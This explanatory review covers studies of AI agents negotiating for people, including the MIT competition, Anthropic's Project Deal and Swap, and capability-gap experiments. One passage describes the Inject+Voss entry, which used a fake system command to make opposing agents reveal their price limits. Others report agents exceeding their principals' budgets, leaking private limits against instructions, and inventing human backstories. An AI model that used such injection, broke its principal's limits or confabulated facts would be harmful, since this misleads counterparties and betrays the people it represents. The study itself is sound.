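This curve gives two measures of concession. Burstiness is the peak speed of concession, calculated as *a* × *b* after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the negotiation outside the steep part of the curve. The steep part lasts about 1.32/*a* turns, so the index for a negotiation of *T* turns is 1 − 1.32/(*aT*). With five turns and a pace *a* of 1, the steep part lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.74, which describes a negotiator who holds firm, concedes in one burst and holds firm again. With a pace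 of 0.3, the steep part lasts 4.4 turns and the index is 0.12, which describes steady movement throughout.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

People split the surplus evenly, while two of the models gave all of it to the buyer. Burstiness among buyers was 0.39 for people and between 0.18 and 0.29 for the models. The buyer agents centred their offers on $225,000, the seller's limit, which they were not supposed to know. One likely reason is that the seller agents often revealed it early, against their instructions.

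The prices are better evidence than the curves, because each negotiation lasted only five or six turns and so each four-part curve rests on very few offers. The anchor, *d*, can't be a negotiator's initial offer, as Shah and colleagues describe it. It is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, and a buyer who opened above the seller would have closed the deal at once. The index also doesn't measure how far anyone moved. GPT-4.1-mini scores almost zero as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues read as a sign of over-compliance, but its offers centred on $225,000 and it bought at $225,000, so the seller seems to have done most of the conceding.

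A second experiment varied each side's bargaining power by changing its outside option and time pressure. A seller with another good offer and no hurry should get a higher price than a desperate one. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios when the prompt included details of the house and its neighbours. GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. With o4-mini, the price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what bargaining power should produce.

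Having a good alternative may not help someone much when they bargain through such an agent, because the agent doesn't use it. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is weak evidence for that. Liang and Xu's stronger models did respond to differences in patience, another form of bargaining power, although less than theory predicts.

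### The MIT negotiation competition

In both of these studies the researchers wrote the instructions, but in February 2025 a team from MIT and Johns Hopkins University invited the public to write them. The team modelled the contest on the tournaments of computer strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between agents from 278 entrants. A later version, which Liang and Xu cite, reports 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

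Each entry was a written prompt, and every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. A standard preface instructed the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and then competed in a preliminary round over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In each task, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role (such as buyer and seller), for a total of 392 negotiations per agent.

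Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on four things:

- Value claimed is what the agent won for its own side. For the chair, it was the gap between the price and the agent's outside option, or zero without a deal.
- Value created is the two sides' combined points, and it applied only to the rental and job contracts, where there were several terms to trade. A tenant who cares mostly about the move-in date can accept a higher rent in return for it, and both sides gain.
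- Subjective value is the impression left on the other agent, which filled in a standard questionnaire about fairness, the relationship and its satisfaction.
- Efficiency is the number of messages, with fewer being better.

The agents reached a deal far less often than Liang and Xu's did, on average in 68% of negotiations over the chair, 69% over the job and 63% over the rental. Entrants were trying to win, and some wrote prompts that made their agents hard to deal with. The agents also had real outside options, such as a used-furniture shop, whereas Liang and Xu's agents got nothing if they walked away. The weak model is probably not the cause, since the group of older models that included GPT-4o-mini agreed in 96.8% of Liang and Xu's negotiations.

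To study style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness, sympathy and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed fairly closely with the model's.

Warm agents made more deals, created and claimed more value, and left better impressions. Dominant agents claimed more in the price negotiations, but they had longer conversations and reached deals less often. Warm agents had higher totals because they reached agreement more often. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and their lead in value created was no longer significant.

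Suppose a friendly agent sells 80% of the desks it negotiates over, for an average gain of $14, and a hard one sells 60%, for an average gain of $18. The friendly agent earns more per attempt, $11.20 against $10.80, but a principal who looked only at finished sales would pick the hard one. The entrants seem to have made a similar mistake. After seeing their preliminary results, those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average.

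The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because entrants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones. The analysis adjusted only for dominance. Changing only the tone of a prompt would be a stronger test. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results may also reflect how that model responds to friendliness. A model also produced the impressions, although in a separate check such ratings correlated moderately with those of human negotiators (0.576).

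### Where human negotiation theory held and where it failed

Much of the usual advice to human negotiators also applied to AI agents. Asking questions, thanking the other side and using positive language were all associated with more deals. An entry called The Art of the Deal was told to win by ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it gained little value because it lost so many deals. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well at both making deals and claiming value, as theory would predict for a negotiator who is warm and assertive.

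Preparation also helped. NegoMate, the overall winner according to MIT Sloan, had a prompt that made it reason through its goals, the importance of each term and when to walk away before it negotiated. Human negotiators have had this advice for decades, but few would follow it before each of nearly 400 negotiations. The prompt that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations, apparently the same one, also told the agent to hide this reasoning from the other side. That agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and made the second-best impression of any agent.

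Theory is less reliable on bargaining power. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude. This makes sense for people, but an agent that ignores its alternatives, as Shah and colleagues' models mostly did, might leave when it should stay or accept when it should leave.

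Theory failed most clearly on private information. A person asked to reveal their limit will normally refuse or lie. An entry called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, which means sending text that the other model wrongly treats as an instruction. Its message looked like a system command that asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and assured it that the sender would not see the answer. If the buyer's agent in the desk sale answered such a message honestly, the seller would learn the buyer's $70 limit and have no reason to accept $50.

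The "Voss" in Inject+Voss refers to Chris Voss, a negotiation author. When the other agent offered less than it had revealed it could, Inject+Voss replied with one of his standard questions, "How am I supposed to do that?" The entry's creator, Taivo Pungas, is an executive at Pactum, which sells negotiating software to companies. He reports in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that Inject+Voss took first place for value claimed, and that simpler methods, such as asking an agent to repeat its offers or slowly proposing worse terms, often revealed its limits too.

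Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall ranking. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation carries a penalty, as it does between people. But the penalty existed because the contest scored impressions. Each negotiation was a single encounter, with no later deals in which the other side could retaliate. Someone selling one used desk through a market that keeps no record of sellers' conduct would face no such penalty, so the buyer would depend on their own agent to recognise the trick.

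## What happens when one side has the stronger model

The MIT competition gave every entrant the same model. In an open market, buyers and sellers will pick different models, and some will pay for better ones. A capability gap, meaning a difference in strength between the two sides' models, could decide who gets most of the $30 surplus in the desk sale.

### Nine models as buyers and sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over vehicles, electronic devices and real estate. They collected real list prices and asked GPT-4o to estimate what each product had cost the seller. Both agents saw the list price, but only the seller's agent saw the cost and only the buyer's agent saw the budget. The researchers instructed the agents to refuse any price below cost or above budget. The buyer's agent made the first offer, and the talks failed if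 they reached 30 rounds without a deal.

The models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself, over 50 products. Each pair negotiated over each product at five buyer budgets: 120% of the list price, the list price, the midpoint between list price and cost, the cost, and 80% of the cost. The lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so no price should be acceptable to both sides and the agents should walk away.

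Zhu and colleagues measured advantage by the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a share of the list price. A car listed at $20,000 that sells for $18,800 has a rate of 6%. OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and GPT-3.5 did worst in both roles. Among six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger ones got better prices in both roles.

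A seller that holds out for high prices can still earn little overall. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many but made little profit on each. GPT-4.1 best balanced profit per sale with number of sales, and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

To put a price on the gap, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all seven of these pairings completed:

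| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −7% |

GPT-3.5 paid only 2% more than R1 as a buyer, but R1 got only about 6% off, so GPT-3.5 gave up half the discount that R1 won. Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than the last column suggests, because it measures the price and their costs stay the same. Suppose a product is listed at $100 and cost the seller $80. At the average discounts in the table, R1 would sell it to itself for about $94 and make $14, while GPT-3.5 would sell it for about $83 and make less than $3.

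The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller's model, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's. The visible list price may explain some of this, because a strong seller can stay close to it whoever is buying, which leaves a weak buyer little to lose. A weak buyer might lose more on an item with no list price, such as a used desk.

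### Mistakes that hurt the agent's own side

Zhu and colleagues also counted four kinds of error, the most serious of which is breaking the principal's limit. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.76% of cases and sold below cost in 7.91%. The paper's text reports that GPT-3.5 went over budget in more than 10% of cases, but its table gives 6.25%. No model overspent with the two most generous of the five budgets, so GPT-3.5's average for the other three would be roughly 10.4%, which may explain the higher figure.

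The three best bargainers, o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, exceeded the budget in 2% to 3% of cases, compared with only 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini is not a safe choice in general. In the supply-chain study by Liang and Xu, 36.2% of its deals left one side with a loss. A buyer's agent in that study had to estimate its profit from uncertain demand, which is harder than comparing a price with a stated budget.

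Some buyers paid more than the list price when their budget allowed it. The seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents answered despite instructions to keep the budget private unless necessary. The seller then anchored on that figure. The two DeepSeek models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 never overpaid in this way. In other negotiations, the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out without a deal. This happened mostly to weak buyers with small budgets.

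The fourth error is settling early. Average discounts were nearly nine points lower with the most generous budgets than with the tightest, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with money to spend stop bargaining once the price falls below their ceiling. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within it. Comparing the list-price budget with the 120% budget would be a fairer test, since neither requires a discount.

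Zhu and colleagues did little to tune the instructions, and every negotiation was a simulation over products that nobody wanted to buy.

### Project Deal's four markets

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which they received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

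The agents then traded for a week on Slack, the office messaging service. A program picked agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. People could not step in, and the agents did not consult them.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real, and people honoured its 186 deals by exchanging the goods. Participants did not learn which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had filled in a survey about all four.

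The main estimates compare having Opus with having Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.63 points | 0.057 |
| Price when the seller has Opus | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
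| Price when the buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.217 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a lot, since the average participant in the real run took part in about 5.4, counting each deal for both people involved. This is also the most reliable result. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and its regression compares each person with themselves across Runs B and C, so it doesn't matter that some people owned more attractive things than others. Only people whose model changed between the two runs affect the estimate.

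The price estimates come from a regression on all 782 deals in the four runs:

price = item's baseline + run's baseline + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*

*S* is 1 if the seller's agent is Opus and 0 if it is Haiku, and *B* is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. Because every item has its own baseline, the regression measures how the price of the same item changed when a different model sold or bought it, which is possible for the 161 items that sold at least twice. For an item that two Haiku agents would trade at $20, the formula predicts $22.68 if only the seller has Opus and $17.55 if only the buyer does. If both have Opus, the predicted price is $20.23, so the advantages almost cancel out.

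The average price across all runs was $20.05, so each effect is 12% to 13% of a typical price. Some individual gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's estimate for buyers, probably because the raw averages cover different items.

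### Limits of the price estimates

Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but it could compare prices only for items that sold. Suppose Haiku sells a lamp to whoever asks first, while Opus sells it only in runs where a keen buyer turns up. Opus's average price will be higher, partly because the runs where it didn't sell the lamp are left out. Anthropic accepts that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

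A gap between users of two models in one market also doesn't show what would happen if everyone upgraded, because Opus agents may have bought things that Haiku agents would otherwise have bought. The all-Opus real run had 186 deals and the other three runs averaged about 199, so there is no sign that better models increased the total number of deals. This is weak evidence, since one of the other three runs was also all Opus.

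The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues using the company's money. Anthropic points out that companies would have stronger incentives to exploit a weak agent. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits from a finding that people do better with the more expensive one. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* repeat the same figures, and no outside group seems to have reanalysed the data.

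### Whether people noticed

Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out, which could weaken any safeguard that relies on a person approving the deal.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic describes one end of the scale as unfair to one party and the other end as unfair to the other party. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, Haiku users who sold for too little and Haiku users who paid too much would have pulled the average in opposite directions, so it could have stayed near 4 even if both had noticed.

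The survey also asked people to rank their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. The difference is not significant (p = 0.345), but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to reach significance. The result is compatible with people noticing no difference or with a modest preference for Opus. People may also have cared more about what they got than about paying $2 less for it.

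### Instructions against model strength

Some volunteers asked for a friendly agent and others for a hard one, and Claude read the interviews to identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from sellers in that group were not significantly more likely to sell. The items that did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for that, the gain was around $1 and not significant (p = 0.275). Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more, which was also not significant.

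The MIT competition, by contrast, found large differences between prompts. The two results are consistent if most people's instructions are too vague to change much. The winning entries in the competition gave the model a procedure to follow, not just a style such as "negotiate hard". Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later trial with books, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

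### Tests between companies in 2026

One of Liang and Xu's tests paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, two models from the same maker, like Opus and Haiku. All 480 negotiations between them ended in a deal. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller. The GPT-5.2 seller's profit averaged $931 and the GPT-5-mini seller's averaged $680. GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller, for 2.46 rounds against 2.03. The choice of seller again mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by only 2.7 points.

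So far this agrees with Project Deal. Liang and Xu then had the strongest models of three companies bargain with each other, in 1,440 negotiations that all ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, with the results for each model against itself added from their main experiment, which used the same conditions:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
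|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

A model can be strong in one role and weak in the other. Qwen3-Max got the largest share from every seller when it was buying, but gave away the most to every buyer when it was selling. GPT-5.2 was close to the opposite, a tough seller that got the least as a buyer. Someone who only buys would do best with Qwen3-Max, and a shop would do best with GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro.

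Liang and Xu consider Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model in these mixed pairings, partly because its average share as a buyer was 66.7%. That average includes purchases from the soft Qwen sellers, while the average for Qwen's own buyers does not. For someone who buys and sells equally often, Gemini still comes out ahead, taking on average about 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max.

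They conclude that a stronger model's advantage in dividing the surplus does not carry over from one company's models to another's. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because all three models were their makers' best and each captured between 98% and 100% of the available surplus when bargaining with itself. A test of the claim would need to match a weak model from one company against a strong one from another. Zhu and colleagues did this, and R1 beat GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models in either role.

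*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports results for OpenAI and Google models, each averaged over five opponents. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got 24.3% of the surplus. The larger Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded little as a seller and took 72.6%, though it closed the fewest deals in that role, 91.7%. Conceding less explains much of the stronger model's advantage here, as it did for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's o3 closed the most deals in both roles, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it closed fewer than average with every budget. A model's tendency to close deals can therefore change with the set-up, so a ranking from a single experiment is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

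### Whether paid agents would widen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents that differ in quality and number. The argument for expecting these disparities is that better models get better terms and cost more, so people and firms with more money will get better terms. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds a feedback loop in which the winners spend their gains on better agents. Zhu and colleagues picture consumers with small models on their phones bargaining with merchants whose large models run in data centres.

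The evidence for the first step is fairly good, at least for strong and weak models from the same company. No experiment has tested the loop. Project Deal lasted a week, and participants couldn't spend their winnings on a better model.

Whether a stronger model is worth paying for depends on the size and number of a person's deals. Saving $2.45 on an occasional $20 purchase won't cover an expensive subscription, but a merchant that earns an extra $2.68 on each of 10,000 sales makes an extra $26,800. If a better agent saves 2% on a $400,000 house, the buyer keeps $8,000, and almost any buyer could afford the best model for a few hours of negotiation if its maker sells access by use. The gap is therefore likely to hurt people most in frequent small deals with large firms, where each loss is too small to notice.

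As models improve, the gap seems likely to shrink for outright blunders. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of deals between models of the weakest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the strongest. The gap is less likely to shrink for haggling, because how a deal is split depends on how the two agents compare. GPT-5-mini almost never made a loss-making deal, but it still did worse against GPT-5.2.

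A weaker model can be told to hold out, though. When Liang and Xu changed the patience stated in the prompts, the buyer's share moved by about 40 points, more than twice the effect of switching between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. But in a real market both sides could give their agents the same instruction.

A second reply is that a weak agent may be better than none. People who hate haggling, or don't have time for it, would gain a representative, and *Agentic Inequality* accepts that cheap, capable agents could reduce existing disadvantages by doing work that used to need costly experts. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar point, that agents could weaken the power online platforms have over their users. If a weak agent pays $60 for the desk when a strong one would have paid $50, the buyer still gains $10 on a purchase that might not have happened otherwise.

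Project Deal can't settle whether a weaker agent is still better than no agent, because it had no market in which people did their own bargaining. Its participants seemed to value the service, and 46% said they would pay for it. But a weak agent that breaks its limits can leave its user worse off than having no agent, as when it pays $75 for a desk that is worth $70 to the buyer.

Posted prices also limit the damage, because the stronger agent can't negotiate a better price. Most consumer purchases still have posted prices. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large assistant scaled back checkout inside its chat window in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchants' own checkouts. A fixed price would have stopped the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment from paying more than the list price. But model strength still affects what an agent buys. In the simulated shops of Li and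 colleagues, a smaller model rarely found the best product, even with the program that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Proposals for narrowing the gap

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists two remedies that others have suggested, a baseline agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability. Matching agents by capability would make the split fairer, but weak agents would then deal with each other, and GPT-4o-mini made its loss-making deals against a copy of itself. Similarity is also hard to judge, because the results between companies would put Qwen3-Max in a high class as a buyer and a low one as a seller.

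Changing the rules of the market would avoid the need to rank models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) says that existing agent protocols cover access, payment and identity but not who gets an item that several agents want, and recommends looking to auctions. It cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that bargaining without such rules is unbalanced. Their study did not compare bargaining with an auction, so it can't show that an auction would help, but there is a good theoretical reason to think it would.

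In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each buyer submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three buyers bid their true limits of $70, $62 and $55 for the desk, the first gets it for $62. Bidding less than $70 would not lower that buyer's price and could lose them the desk, so the best bid is the buyer's true limit. A weak model can submit that number as well as a strong one. But if only one person wants the desk, the two agents have to haggle.

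## How well an agent knows what its person wants

An agent can bid its buyer's true limit for the desk only if it knows what the desk is worth to the buyer. The buyer can tell the agent in a prompt, or the agent can interview the buyer or look through the buyer's past purchases and returns. Researchers call this preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants well enough to act for them.

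Each method leaves gaps. People writing a prompt can easily leave out what seems obvious to them, and an interview covers only what the interviewer thinks to ask. Past purchases show what someone chose, but not why, or whether they want another. After a short interview in Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. With his purchase history, the agent might have avoided the duplicate, but it could equally have concluded that he liked that model.

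With a gap like this, an agent can bargain well and still get its buyer a bad deal. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $70 for a desk with drawers but only $45 for one without, and told the agent only to find a desk for at most $70. A desk with drawers is available for $50, and one without for $42. The agent buys the cheaper desk and counts a gain of 70 − 42 = $28, but the buyer gains only $3. The other desk would have given the buyer a gain of $20. Haggling another $2 off the desk without drawers would recover only $2 of the $17 difference.

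Agents can also fill gaps by making things up. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place and now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The outing went ahead and the invented details did no harm, but an agent that invented a preference could spend its principal's money on it.

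### A market for books

Anthropic designed Project Swap, published in September 2026, as a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. There were 201 of them, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish press account that cites Anthropic's report. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and struck deals with each other on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer book they would enjoy.

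Project Deal relied on a survey after the trading to find out whether people were satisfied. In Project Swap, participants also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, so Anthropic could compare each participant's ranking with the agent's. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs.

Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent gets a pair right if it ranks the same book higher as its person does. At 61%, an agent gets about 27 pairs right, compared with an average of 22.5 from guessing. Statisticians often subtract the share of pairs ranked differently from the share ranked the same, which here gives 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22. On this scale, identical rankings score 1 and guesses average 0.

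Anthropic calls the match surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But it is hard to tell how much of the match came from the conversation, because some books are more popular than others. An agent that had never spoken to the person could rank the ten books by general popularity and probably beat 50%.

By a rough calculation, an agent that agrees with its person on 61% of pairs, and is free to take the book it ranks first out of ten, would on average get one that the person likes less than their third favourite but more than their fourth. A random pick would on average fall midway between the fifth and sixth. The calculation assumes that people's tastes and agents' estimates both follow a bell curve, in which case 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between them. A person's favourite of ten books is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than their typical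 book, so the agent's pick would be 0.34 × 1.54, or about 0.52, standard deviations better.

### Good trades on poor information

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what they did not know about their participants. An example shows how both can be true. Ana has a history book but would prefer a crime novel, and Ben has a crime novel but would prefer a history book. Suppose each person's preferred book is worth 1 to them and the other 0.5. If Ana's agent believes that she prefers history and Ben's believes that he prefers crime, both agents are right not to trade, given what they believe. Ana and Ben each keep a book worth 0.5 to them, when a swap would have given each of them a book worth 1.

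This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of loss. A researcher can find the best allocation according to the participants' own rankings and the best according to the agents' beliefs, then score both by the participants' rankings. The difference between the scores is the loss from missing information, and any further shortfall in the actual trades is the loss from bad trading.

If missing information is the main problem, better questions would help more than better haggling. A question is worth asking when the answer could change the deal. If there were a one-in-four chance that the desk buyer cared about drawers, asking would be worth about $4.25, a quarter of the $17 at stake. Answering might take ten seconds, which costs about eight cents for someone who values an hour at $30. The agents in Visa's shopping tests often failed to ask such questions.

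Books are a difficult case because people can't state their taste in reading as exactly as, say, the width of an alcove. Agents should do better when the principal's needs are easy to describe and check. But Anthropic's employees probably have more practice at talking to Claude than most people, and they were choosing among books that colleagues had brought. An agent could do worse after a five-minute chat with a stranger about furnishing a flat.

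### Changing the models and the instructions

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions to the agents. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Realtid reports the sizes of these effects. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus produced a gain six times as large, or about 0.12. If the 0.02 is rounded, the gain from Opus could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.15.

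Realtid does not explain what the scale measures. One natural scale would run evenly from 0 for a person's tenth choice to 1 for their first, with each place worth 0.11. On that scale, Opus would move a person up about one place, and ruthlessness would move them up less than a fifth of a place. The numbers would mean something different if the scale measured how close each person came to the best result available to them.

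Anthropic collected the participants' rankings to judge how well the agents represented them, so the score probably uses those rankings. If it instead used each agent's guess at its person's taste, the gain of 0.12 would show only that Opus is better at getting the books it estimates its person wants.

The order of the two effects is more certain than their size, since Anthropic reports the order itself. Realtid's account also differs from Anthropic's in some details. It dates the swap to September, the month of publication, although the participants were choosing summer reading. It also describes the ruthless and considerate instructions as part of the employees' swap, whereas Anthropic says it changed the instructions in the re-runs.

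Two things could explain why a better model gains so much if bad trading caused little of the shortfall. Opus may learn more from the same chat, so part of its gain would come from understanding its person better. Opus agents may also get good books that Haiku agents would otherwise have got, as may have happened in Project Deal.

### People who write their own prompts

In Project Swap, Anthropic decided whether an agent would be ruthless. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) left such choices to the participants, who wrote instructions for the buyers' and sellers' agents that negotiated for them. The researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. If anything, outcomes varied more when agents negotiated, contrary to one prediction that agents would make outcomes more alike.

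*Agentic Interactions* also matched agents with different counterparties, which shows whether an agent does well consistently or just met an easy opponent. It reports that results varied with the identity and characteristics of the person who wrote the agent's instructions, and that these mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more.

Imas and colleagues use the term machine fluency for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals. In an abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Agentic interactions*, 2025), they report that people differ significantly in this ability and that individual characteristics predict it. They see it as a new source of inequality. Someone could therefore pay for the best model and still get a poor deal because they described their wishes badly.

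Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, in which participants bargained over cars, list prompts that set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, as bad and prompts with rich instructions as good. A limit rules out some deals but doesn't rank the rest. An agent that knows only its ceiling has little reason to keep bargaining once the price is below it, which fits the early settling that Zhu and colleagues reported. The limits in an operating envelope can therefore prevent a disaster without producing a good deal.

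The talk also compared AI agents with human ones. An estate agent works for money, pride and status, and the contract is supposed to direct these motives towards the client's interests. An AI agent has a prompt instead of a contract, and its tendencies come from training that the client cannot inspect. But the client can test it. A desk seller could run the same prompt against ten practice buyers, see that the agent always gives in at $45, and rewrite the prompt before the real sale, which would be hard to do with an estate agent.

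Imas and colleagues also warn of "specification hazard": an AI agent might work hard and still do badly because its instructions differ slightly from what its principal wants. The name recalls moral hazard, the economist's term for an agent slacking off when its client can't observe how hard it works.

### Whether the results conflict

Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions, and Imas and colleagues found that who wrote the instructions mattered a great deal. These results mostly answer different questions.

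Anthropic measured the average effect of a negotiating style, while Imas and colleagues measured how much outcomes varied between people. Outcomes can vary widely even when a style has no average effect. Suppose two car sellers both ask for a tough agent. One explains when to hold firm and when to give way, and earns $300 more than a seller with a polite agent would. The other writes "never back down", loses some sales, and earns $300 less on average. Toughness then has no average effect, but the two sellers' results differ by $600.

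The comparisons also depend on how much the alternatives differ. Haiku and Opus are at opposite ends of Anthropic's range, while the two sets of instructions in Project Swap presumably came from people who know how to write prompts. Comparing Opus with its predecessor, or a careful prompt with a careless one, might have shown that instructions matter more than the model. Liang and Xu did find this when they changed the patience stated in their prompts.

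Imas and colleagues compared the influence of the prompt's author with that of shared information and code. They did not compare strong and weak models, so their result does not show that a good prompt can make up for a weak model. The MIT competition can't show this either, because it used only one model.

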